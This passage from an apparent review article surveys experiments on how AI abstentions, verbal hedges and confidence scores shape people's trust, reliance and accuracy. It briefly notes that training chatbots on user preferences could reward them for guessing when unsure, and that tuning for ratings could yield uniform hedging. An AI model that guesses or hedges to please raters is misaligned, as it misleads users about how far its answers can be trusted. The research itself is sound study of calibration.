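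Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily, may have affected them. A condition with a visible score is easier to keep in mind than one with a blank, so clinicians may have settled on the conditions that the AI had scored. The second explanation would apply only when an AI declines to answer part of a question. That could be why the wildlife experiment, where the AI declined to answer the whole question, found no such harm, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

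Clinicians also rated patients as slightly harder to diagnose when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they had no AI (1.17) or saw all its scores (1.20). This fits the idea that people take a deferral as a sign of difficulty. But clinicians were no more accurate when the AI deferred than they were alone, so believing that a case is hard may not be enough to improve someone's judgement.

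Clinicians who have used similar tools may be less affected when the AI defers. Among the 181 who had never used a clinical decision support tool in their work, missed treatments rose from 30% with no AI to 43% after a deferral. Among the 78 who had, the rate rose only from 35% to 37%. Jabbour and colleagues present this as exploratory and did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians. Profession alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because missed treatments rose by about as much among physicians (11 points) as among physician assistants and nurse practitioners (10 points). If experience is the cause, training might remove much of the problem, though it would evidently have to involve more than ticking a box.

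Deferrals did not stop clinicians from using the scores they still saw. On the 107 predictions that the AI got mostly right, treatment accuracy rose from 76% with no AI to 81% for clinicians who saw every score and 83% for those who sometimes saw a deferral. A less perfect system would lose a benefit of roughly this size each time it withheld a correct prediction.

### How people rate an AI that declines

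In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people were less satisfied when an AI declined to answer than when it gave a false answer. They asked 599 people to rate an AI's replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were "I am unable to answer that question", and the rest were a mix of true and false answers. People were most satisfied with the true answers. They rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale, so mistaking false answers for true ones does not fully explain why they preferred them to abstentions.

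Giving a reason for abstaining helped when abstentions were rare. When the AI abstained in two of 18 replies, satisfaction with the abstentions rose from 1.23 out of 5 to 1.91 if it added that it had found too little information, or conflicting information. When it abstained in four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Even when abstentions were rare and explained, people were far less satisfied with them than with answers.

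These ratings matter because developers train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer. Nahar and colleagues point out that this training could reward a model for guessing. Kalai and colleagues made the same criticism of tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

People can dislike an abstention without thinking less of the system. Nahar and colleagues found no overall difference in how people rated systems that abstained and systems that never did. However, people with a strong desire for definite answers rated the abstaining systems about 0.4 points lower. They were also worse than others at telling true answers from false ones, so removing abstentions to please them would expose them to more errors that they were less able to spot. Papenmeier and colleagues likewise found that abstaining on ambiguous phrases did not make their system seem less competent or trustworthy.

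Nahar and colleagues found that people rated an AI's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes declined to answer. If an AI declines when it is unsure, its remaining answers should be more reliable, and a sensible user would rely on them more. But in this experiment half of the answers given were false in every group, so people were right not to rate them as more accurate. The result therefore doesn't show whether people would recognise a system whose abstentions had removed its weaker answers.

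### Accepting advice after an abstention

An AI may also withhold advice because the advice would not help, rather than because it is unsure. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) built an algorithm that gave advice only when it was likely to improve the person's decision. People made better decisions with it than with advice given on a fixed basis, and they responded more positively to the advice they received. The better decisions could come partly from better-chosen advice and partly from receiving less of it.

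Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tried to isolate the second effect by keeping the advice equally good throughout. In their judge–advisor experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had two equally good options and two or three clearly worse ones. People never learned whether they had been right.

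One group had an AI that gave advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice when it judged that its input would help. On two of decisions 3 to 6, it displayed only "No advice available." The researchers picked those two decisions at random, so the abstentions were unrelated to doubt or difficulty. On the last two decisions, the AI in both groups always recommended a good option that the person had not chosen. The table shows how often people switched to that option.

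| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perceived experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-perceived experts, roughly the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, accepted more advice from an AI that had sometimes declined to answer. Everyone else accepted less, but not significantly so, although the difference between the two groups' responses was significant. Unlike in the example of the expert and the novice, the response to abstentions was associated with people's confidence in their skills, and their actual accuracy on the earlier decisions did not predict it.

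The abstentions seem to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than caused a rise. For decisions where the self-perceived experts had first chosen a poor option, Wolczynski and colleagues compared acceptance before and after the third to sixth decisions began to differ. Acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% with an AI that always advised, and went from 60.6% to 67.2% with one that sometimes abstained. These figures come from only 182 decisions, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance.

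Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. They suggest that self-perceived experts may tire of weighing each recommendation against their own view and get a rest when the AI abstains. These participants reported less effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), while everyone else reported the same effort either way. But the researchers estimate that the reduction in effort accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the difference needs another explanation.

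One possible explanation is the advice that the comparison group received instead of silence. On two of the middle decisions, the AI that always advised recommended one of two good options, even to people who had already chosen the other. This advice was sound but often pointless, and it could have irritated people who were confident in their choice. Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether experts who met more disagreement later accepted less advice. They found no such pattern, but with only 55 experts in that group, the check could easily have missed one. The experiment may therefore show the benefit of leaving out useless advice as much as the benefit of abstaining.

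The study also provides little evidence about appropriate reliance, because none of the advice was bad. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have made eight good decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the abstentions improved the experts' final accuracy relative to everyone else's, but accepting more advice was bound to help when all of it was sound. If some had been wrong, the same increase in acceptance could have caused experts to make more errors. A real system that abstains when unsure should make fewer errors in the advice it does give, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

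### When an AI's answer crowds out "I don't know"

An AI that always answers makes people much less likely to abstain themselves. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any of them unanswered. Some had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions that it almost always got wrong.

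In three of the experiments, some participants also had money at stake. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| Recorded AI answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% |
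| The same, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| The same, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| AI answers shown to everyone | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

People almost stopped saying that they didn't know when an AI was available, whether they had to ask for its answer or it appeared automatically. When no money was at stake, they got 9.2% of the questions right with the AI and 27.5% without it. They rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it. Since they attempted more questions and still got fewer right, the AI's answers must have replaced some correct answers as well as some "I don't know" responses.

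Financial incentives changed this behaviour only a little. In the experiment with reminders, they reduced the number of questions people asked the AI about from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised people's accuracy with it from 11% to 16%. They also increased how often people declined to answer, by 6 percentage points with the AI and 9 points without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that an AI would weaken the effect of incentives on people's willingness to decline, but they found no evidence for this in any of the three experiments. Incentives made both groups more cautious by a similar amount, so nearly all of the gap between them remained.

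With these stakes, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the same experiment, people without the AI answered about 32% of the questions wrong and 27% right, which works out to a loss of about 3 cents over six questions. People with the AI answered 76% wrong and 16% right, a loss of about 36 cents, so they would have been better off declining every question.

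Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was wrong, this behaviour can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to defeat the AI, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has some reason to trust one about films. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The loss of accuracy is therefore a result of the study's design and does not show how much harm current models do. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more informative, although nobody has tested whether it would be as large if the AI was usually right and its users knew that.

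The AI in these experiments never declined to answer, so they don't show how people would have responded if it had. Predicting that people would have gone back to declining about a third of the questions themselves relies on the same assumption as the simulations, that people who receive an abstention behave like people with no AI. The experiments also don't show whether a hedge would have preserved some of people's caution. An answer such as "possibly red, but I'm not sure" might remind people that they don't know either, or it might just give them an answer to write down.

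### Abstention against a calibrated hedge

None of these experiments compares an abstention with a calibrated hedge on the same cases. Papenmeier and colleagues compared abstentions with plain suggestions. Jabbour and colleagues showed scores, but rescaled them so that 50 marked the cut-off for each condition. A score of 60 therefore did not mean a 60% chance of pneumonia, and the scores on the predictions in question were mostly on the wrong side of the cut-off.

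The closest comparison is in the wildlife experiment, where some pictures carried a message such as "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present", which works somewhat like a hedge. People were right about 59% of the time with this message and 61.9% with the deferral notice alone, which slightly favours abstention. On pictures that the AI had misjudged, people who saw only its prediction did worse than chance, while those who also saw the notice did not, so the notice seems to have offered some protection.

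But the message didn't indicate how doubtful the prediction was. Because Bondi and colleagues had balanced the pictures, the predictions were right exactly half the time on a yes-or-no question. The calibrated figure would have been 50%, which makes the prediction useless to the reader. An ideal reader would therefore have done equally well with either message, and any real reader could only have done worse with the hedge.

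A fair test would need cases on which the AI is unsure but still more accurate than some of the people using it. Going by Papenmeier and colleagues' figures, if their system had made plain suggestions on the ambiguous phrases and been right 55% of the time, people would have labelled about 61% correctly, compared with 69% after an abstention. A hedge would have to improve on plain advice by 8 points to match an abstention. If the suggestions were right 75% of the time, people given plain advice would get about 67.5%, while a reader who knew to follow every suggestion would get 75%. A well-understood hedge could then beat an abstention by 6 points.

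## How hedging words change what people believe and do

A hedge helps only if the reader infers roughly the right amount of doubt from it and then acts sensibly. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists learned long before chatbots existed that the right amount of doubt is hard to convey.

### What readers take the words to mean

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled that an official who asked about the phrase was "somewhat jolted" by this, having taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked members of the board responsible for the estimates what they understood by it. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, according to an account quoted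 by Collins (2018), in *How likely is "likely"?*

Kent and a colleague drew up a scale that gave each phrase a range of percentages, but the CIA concedes in its introduction to the reissued essay that these efforts "did not prevail". Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found that analysts broadly agreed on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but disagreed about much else.

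The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a fixed scale, on which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the scale's terms on readers in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Fordham University reported that when a sentence said heat waves were "very likely" to become more frequent, most people took this to mean a probability of around 70%, and only a small minority gave a figure above 90%. Readers generally interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the scale intended.

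A reader who misjudges the probability behind a chatbot's hedges can still rank its answers correctly, since "very likely" sounds stronger than "likely". But the misreading can cause a mistake when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose someone would treat their own rash only if they were at least 80% sure it was ringworm. If the AI is 95% sure and writes "very likely ringworm", but they take that to mean 70%, they will make an unnecessary trip to the doctor.

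In the multinational study, printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of readers who interpreted the most extreme terms as the IPCC intended. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that even with the numbers in front of them, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions. Budescu told them that readers may have let their own opinions about the climate influence their estimates, although the researchers had stressed that they were not asking for opinions. Similarly, a person who distrusts chatbots may read "very likely (over 90%)" in an AI's answer and assume the real probability is lower.

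Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC print a numerical range beside each probability term and let authors narrow it when the data allowed, for example from the default 60–85% for "likely" to 65–75%. Most chatbots give only the words, so experiments on hedging have mostly tested words without numbers.

### "I'm not sure, but" on medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative of these experiments. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. Participants could use any source, including the internet. Three of the four groups also saw a reply to each question, with links, from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". The researchers had collected these replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and they chose the questions so that Copilot was right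 on four and wrong on four.

Kim and colleagues showed one group replies without hedges. For a second group, half the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For a third, half had an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The replies were otherwise identical. The researchers chose at random which replies to hedge, so hedges were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

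| | No hedges | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy, all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
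| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

(The figures are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and questions, so the rows do not average exactly.)

"I'm not sure" lowered agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by about 9, both statistically significant changes. "It's not clear" also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but those changes could be due to chance. People with no AI did about as well as any other group. They matched the AI's answer 58.4% of the time without seeing it, which means much of the agreement in the other groups was coincidence.

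### How a random hedge could raise accuracy

The hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. Because the AI was right half the time, general caution would not have changed people's accuracy either. The extra information must have come from the participants. Those without an AI nearly always searched the internet, and they got 74.2% of the questions right. When a hedge prompted someone to research an answer they would otherwise have copied, their chance of getting it right rose by about 24 percentage points.

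Participants' accounts of how they answered fit this explanation. Those in the "I'm not sure" group reported searching the internet themselves on 34.1% of questions when the AI hedged and 23.0% when it did not. They reported basing their answer on the AI's on 57.4% of questions when it hedged and 73.2% when it did not.

The results for right and wrong AI answers also suggest that people were checking. Out of 100 wrong AI answers, people who saw no hedges would have accepted 67. People with no AI would have made the same mistake about 35 times, so the AI added about 32 errors. The first-person hedges removed 15 of those, or just under half. They did not make people reject more right answers, which fits with checking because a check usually confirms a right answer.

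People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity, or *d′*) was about 0.8 when the AI's replies had no hedges, 1.2 when they included "I'm not sure" and 1.1 when people had no AI. On these rough figures, unhedged replies made people worse at this than they were alone, and hedges brought them back to about the same level.

Kim and colleagues had not planned the split in advance, which compares only four questions with four others. People without the AI also did worse on the questions it got wrong (64.7% against 77.9% on the others). With a more accurate AI, sending people to do their own research would help less, and could do harm if they trusted a poor search over a good answer.

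In the two hedging groups, hedges also seem to have affected the replies around them. The table shows accuracy for hedged and unhedged replies separately.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No-hedge group | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure" group, unhedged replies | about 93% | 43.6% |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged replies | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear" group, unhedged replies | 94.8% | 32.8% |
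| "It's not clear" group, hedged replies | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People in the "I'm not sure" group did better on the AI's wrong answers even when those answers carried no hedge (43.6%, against 33.0% in the no-hedge group). More than a third of the group's improvement on wrong answers came from these unhedged replies, so the hedges may have worked partly as a general warning about the system. A standing notice would be a simpler way to give that warning, but *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* points out that the major chatbots already carry such notices and people often accept wrong answers anyway.

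Within each group, hedging a reply lowered participants' accuracy somewhat when the AI was right and raised it by more when the AI was wrong. If those effects held for other questions, adding "I'm not sure" to some replies at random would improve accuracy on those replies only if the AI was right less than about 70% of the time. For "It's not clear", the threshold is about 57%. Many current models are more accurate than that on everyday questions, so they would need to hedge wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones for hedging to help.

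### Why "I'm not sure" put people off

The wording that improved accuracy most also made people least keen to use the system. Their desire to use it averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 when it never hedged and 3.36 when it hedged impersonally. One participant called it "very non-committal". But beliefs about the system's competence and honesty hardly differed between the groups.

People seem to have read the two kinds of hedge differently. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty, 51.5% of the "It's not clear" group mentioned conflicting information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% of the "I'm not sure" group. The "I'm not sure" group more often blamed the AI's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%). A few people suspected the hedges were there to avoid liability or to make the system seem more human, and neither belief gives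 people much reason to check an answer.

Kim and colleagues think that first-person wording strengthens a message by engaging readers more. They therefore warn against first-person statements of confidence, which might increase overreliance. The title of another study, *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024), suggests instead that first-person wording weakens confident claims. Perhaps "I" marks a statement as one speaker's opinion. Either explanation would account for the medical experiment's finding that "I'm not sure" lowered people's confidence more than "It's not clear" did, so that finding does not show which is right.

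### When people believe a hedge but can't act on it

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied people who had little besides the AI's reply, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up. In the main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high-school physics, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers separately measured each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities.

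When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers to the multiple-choice questions were and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for the models' internal confidence and for readers' estimates.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
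| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about their own errors, but most of it never reached the reader. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject judged the multiple-choice answers no better than people who did not.

Steyvers and colleagues next had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' internal confidence. Some explanations were long, some short, and some only the opening statement. Each step up in expressed confidence raised people's own confidence estimates.

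People were also more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after the bare statement. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra text did not help people spot errors: the average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Three paragraphs of reasoning after an opening "I'm not sure" may therefore undo some of the warning.

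To test whether better-matched hedges would help, the researchers reanalysed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the AI's real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the ordinary explanations. This only simulates a well-hedged AI, because the participants had seen a mixture of apt and misleading hedges and so had no chance to learn that the hedges were reliable. People using a model that always hedged aptly might respond more strongly.

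When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants made better estimates but did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions.

This is less of a failure than it sounds. Suppose a question has four options and the AI gives its answer a 40% chance of being right. The other three then average 20% each, so a reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose the AI's answer, even if they understand that it is doubtful. The hedge would be useful if the reader could look the answer up, ask someone or leave the question blank. Participants in the experiment could do none of these, so it shows that people can understand hedges but gives little evidence of how they would act on them.

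### Hedges that match the errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared ideal hedges with the kind a real model could produce. In the study's puzzle task, a person describes a piece ("the pink spiral") and an AI picks it out and places it. The person cannot see the board, so they depend on the AI's account of what it did. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people, who decided whether to accept each move or to step in by undoing it, asking a question or giving clearer instructions. The AI, GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

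| What the AI's message contained | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| A precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description gave them something to compare with the instruction. When the researchers used the answer key to add hedges to wrong moves only, people accepted far fewer wrong moves and almost as many right ones. They did about as well as a separate group who could see the board.

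Real systems can't use the correct answers to decide where to hedge, so in the last condition the researchers used the model's own estimates of how likely each piece was to be the right one. They added a hedge when those estimates were spread over many pieces. This measure barely detected errors. Of the 42 moves it flagged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. The hedges still made people less likely to accept correct moves. When a correct move carried a hedge, people accepted it 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who saw the description alone. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge was slightly higher than among people who saw no hedges at all (62% against 56%), so the lack of a hedge may have reassured people.

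The overall difference between these hedges and the plain description was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not prove that they did harm. But they clearly did worse than the ideal hedges.

These hedges were nearly as uninformative as Kim and colleagues' random ones, which did improve accuracy. The most likely reason for the difference is that the people answering medical questions could use a search engine, while the people judging the puzzle had only the message. A badly placed hedge therefore gave the puzzle judges a reason to doubt but no way to resolve it. They could choose to question the AI, but they got no reply because they were judging recordings. In a live exchange, a needless question about a correct move might take only a few seconds.

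### The same hedge from a different AI

How readers interpret a hedge also depends on what else they know about the speaker. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured this with a quiz game in *Rel-A.I*. Players saw a question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the AI, gaining points if it was right and losing them if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, which scored nothing. Each of the three experiments had 50 players, and every player saw replies from more than one AI. The researchers could therefore compare the same person's responses to different AIs, which was useful because people differ a lot in how they use words like "likely", though each person uses them fairly consistently.

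In one experiment, one AI used only confident and moderately confident phrases, and another used the same moderate phrases along with doubtful ones. Players relied on confident phrases about 95% of the time, moderate ones roughly half the time, and doubtful ones about 10% of the time. They relied on the moderate phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the less confident AI. "I'm pretty sure" sounds more confident from an AI that usually says "it could be" than from one that is normally certain.

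If every model hedges in its own way, it makes sense for people to interpret each phrase in light of how that model usually speaks. Developers therefore cannot set how people interpret "I'm pretty sure" by calibrating that phrase alone, because changing how often the model says "I'm certain" will change how people interpret everything else it says.

Players also relied on hedged phrases more often for college mathematics than for law (58.5% versus 49.6% of the time for moderate phrases, and 14.6% versus 7.3% for doubtful ones). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as calculators, although a language model generates its answers to mathematical and legal questions in the same way.

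Their findings about friendliness are weaker than they first appear. An AI that opened half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" seemed much warmer to players, but the greeting increased their reliance on it by less than 2%. The paper's abstract reports a 30% increase for AIs that people perceive as more competent, but this comes from grouping players by how their impressions of the two AIs differed. It shows that people rely more on an AI they think is competent, not that a greeting increases reliance by 30%. Hiding the answers probably magnified all these effects, since in ordinary use people can also judge whether an answer makes sense.

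*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier study by the same group, found that people relied heavily on a model's answers by default and that even slight miscalibration had long-term effects on how they used it. Zhou and colleagues describe this study and another group's as showing that people who start with an overconfident system keep misjudging when to rely on it, even after its confidence becomes accurate. Existing users may therefore take time to adjust after a developer improves a model's hedges.

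### Moderate doubt and good ratings

Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play *Codenames*, a game in which players guess words from short clues, with help from an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest when the AI expressed medium uncertainty, whether or not it was accurate.

An accurate AI ought to sound surer than an inaccurate one, so if people prefer the same moderate hedge from both, they are responding at least partly to tone. A developer who tuned a model to maximise these ratings could end up with one that hedges every answer in the same way. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty but say that accuracy should come first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak. A wrong guess in a word game has no real consequences, and people may want a different tone from an AI that is helping them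 choose a medicine.

### Whether people dislike uncertain advice

Much of this reflects an old worry that people won't listen to an adviser who admits doubt. Psychologists call the tendency to treat an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic. It is a reasonable shortcut when confident people tend to know more, but it works poorly with an AI that is equally fluent in every answer. Rude (2023) lists some studies in which experts gained credibility by making predictions more precise than their knowledge justified, and others in which experts who gave a range seemed just as credible, or more so.

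Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, showed that part of the disagreement comes from confusing how sure the adviser sounds with how certain the advice is. An adviser who says "There is a 60% chance that the home team will win", for example, expresses doubt about the match without sounding unsure of their own judgement. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about uncertain events, such as sports matches. They rated advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a percentage or a range, or for calling one outcome "more likely" than another.

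When people had to choose between two advisers, most picked the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was "probably", which people disliked when an otherwise confident adviser added it. This is a problem for chatbots because "probably" is among the most natural hedges in English.

Results from AI systems mostly fit this pattern. In the quiz game, players rated the less confident AI as less competent than the confident one (2.45 against 3.35 out of 5), and 39.8% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident one. In the medical experiment, "I'm not sure" made people want to use the system less, but "It's not clear" did not.

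But sports results differ from most questions people ask a chatbot. Nobody can know who will win on Saturday, so an adviser who gives odds seems well informed. Somebody already knows whether a drug is safe to take with alcohol, so an AI that gives a 60% chance reveals a gap in its knowledge. Rude suggests that considering what kind of uncertainty people think they face might reconcile the conflicting studies. If that is right, people may be less forgiving of doubt about facts than about forecasts.

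The medical questions were factual, yet people accepted "It's not clear" without liking the system any less. But that wording also led more of them to think that the question was hard or the evidence mixed. That is sometimes true, but when the answer is in every textbook and the model has failed to learn it, "It's not clear" gives the wrong reason for the doubt and may discourage someone from doing a quick search that would settle the question. "I'm not sure" correctly attributes the doubt to the model, and it also improved people's answers most in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

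## How percentages and confidence labels change reliance

Unlike "I'm not sure", a percentage lets people compare the AI's chance of being right with their own. In experiments, people usually follow an AI more when its stated confidence is high than when it is low, but their decisions often don't improve as a result.

### Following the score without becoming more accurate

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether Americans in a 1994 census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each American, such as age, occupation and marital status. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. In each case they first answered alone, then chose between their own answer and the AI's, and then learned which had been right. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence,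 stated as "The model's prediction is correct N times out of 10" for similar individuals.

Zhang and colleagues chose cases that spread the AI's confidence evenly from 50% to 100%. This gave them many low-confidence predictions to study, but it lowered the AI's accuracy from about 84% to 75%. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time.

People who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who saw no scores chose it about equally often whether it was sure or unsure. The same pattern appeared when participants couldn't see the AI's prediction and had to decide whether to hand the decision over to it. The designers had hoped for this pattern, but people who saw scores were no more accurate in their final decisions than people who didn't.

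Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. A low score gave people a reason to doubt the AI, but they had no better answer of their own. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the AI already, so they had few answers to change.

The researchers had tried to give some participants an advantage by pairing them with an AI that was not given marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. This made no clear difference, perhaps because leaving out that fact lowered the AI's accuracy by only one percentage point. Each of the eight versions of the experiment had only nine participants, so the study could also have missed an improvement of a few points.

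### Why the mistakes have to differ

Suppose an AI is confident on 50 of 100 cases and unsure on the other 50. Two people are equally accurate without the AI, but only one of them struggles with the same cases as the AI.

| | AI | Person with the AI's weaknesses | Person with different weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI is confident | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Accuracy when the AI is unsure | 60% | 55% | 75% |
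| Overall accuracy alone | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy if they follow the AI only when it is confident | – | 72.5% | 82.5% |

Either person could get 75% by always following the AI. If they instead use the score to decide when to follow it, the person whose weaknesses differ from the AI's gains 7.5 points, while the person who shares the AI's weaknesses loses 2.5 points, even though this is a sensible way to use the score.

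This applies when someone has to choose between their own answer and the AI's. If they can also see a doctor or search the internet, a low confidence score can help them even when they know less than the AI does.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed the study in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* to give people and AI a better chance of correcting each other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer law-school admission test questions, and chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as a person. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and participants earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, so they could not earn it by copying the AI.

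People judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, compared with 82% when they worked alone. On the other two tasks, an admission test and book reviews, people with this help also did better than both the AI and people working alone. Their accuracy improved by about a fifth on the test but by only 2% on the book reviews. The beer reviews and the test included more questions that people found hard and the AI got right than the book reviews did. Adding explanations to the confidence scores did not improve accuracy further on any task.

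In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence scores. Someone who accepted the AI's other 25 answers would get 24 right. If they judged the 25 low-confidence reviews themselves, with the usual 82% accuracy, they would get another 20.5 right on average, for an overall accuracy of 89%.

That matches the result for beer reviews, but it doesn't prove that people worked this way. Every group with an AI saw its confidence score, so Bansal and colleagues could not separate the benefit of the score from the benefit of the recommendation. Without the score, people might have done just as well by noticing when the AI's answer looked wrong.

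### Labels, percentages and what people take them to mean

Participants in those experiments saw dozens of scores and learned after each case whether the AI had been right, whereas a chatbot user may see one score and never learn whether the answer was correct. *When Should I Trust This?* tested such first impressions on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about houseplant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug.

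Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble with the same information as the label, or icons for the chatbot's sources. Another version combined the source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree". The researchers varied correctness and stated confidence independently, so high confidence was as common on wrong answers as on right ones.

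People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The same groups rated correct answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The confidence markers carried no information about whether an answer was correct, but they changed the ratings as much as correctness did. Both differences were small, and even the low-confidence answers scored well above the middle of the scale.

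Percentages drew the least initial trust, significantly less than labels or source icons, though the differences were again small. The average combines people who saw 85% with people who saw 30%, and low trust is a reasonable response to 30%, so the result doesn't necessarily count against percentages.

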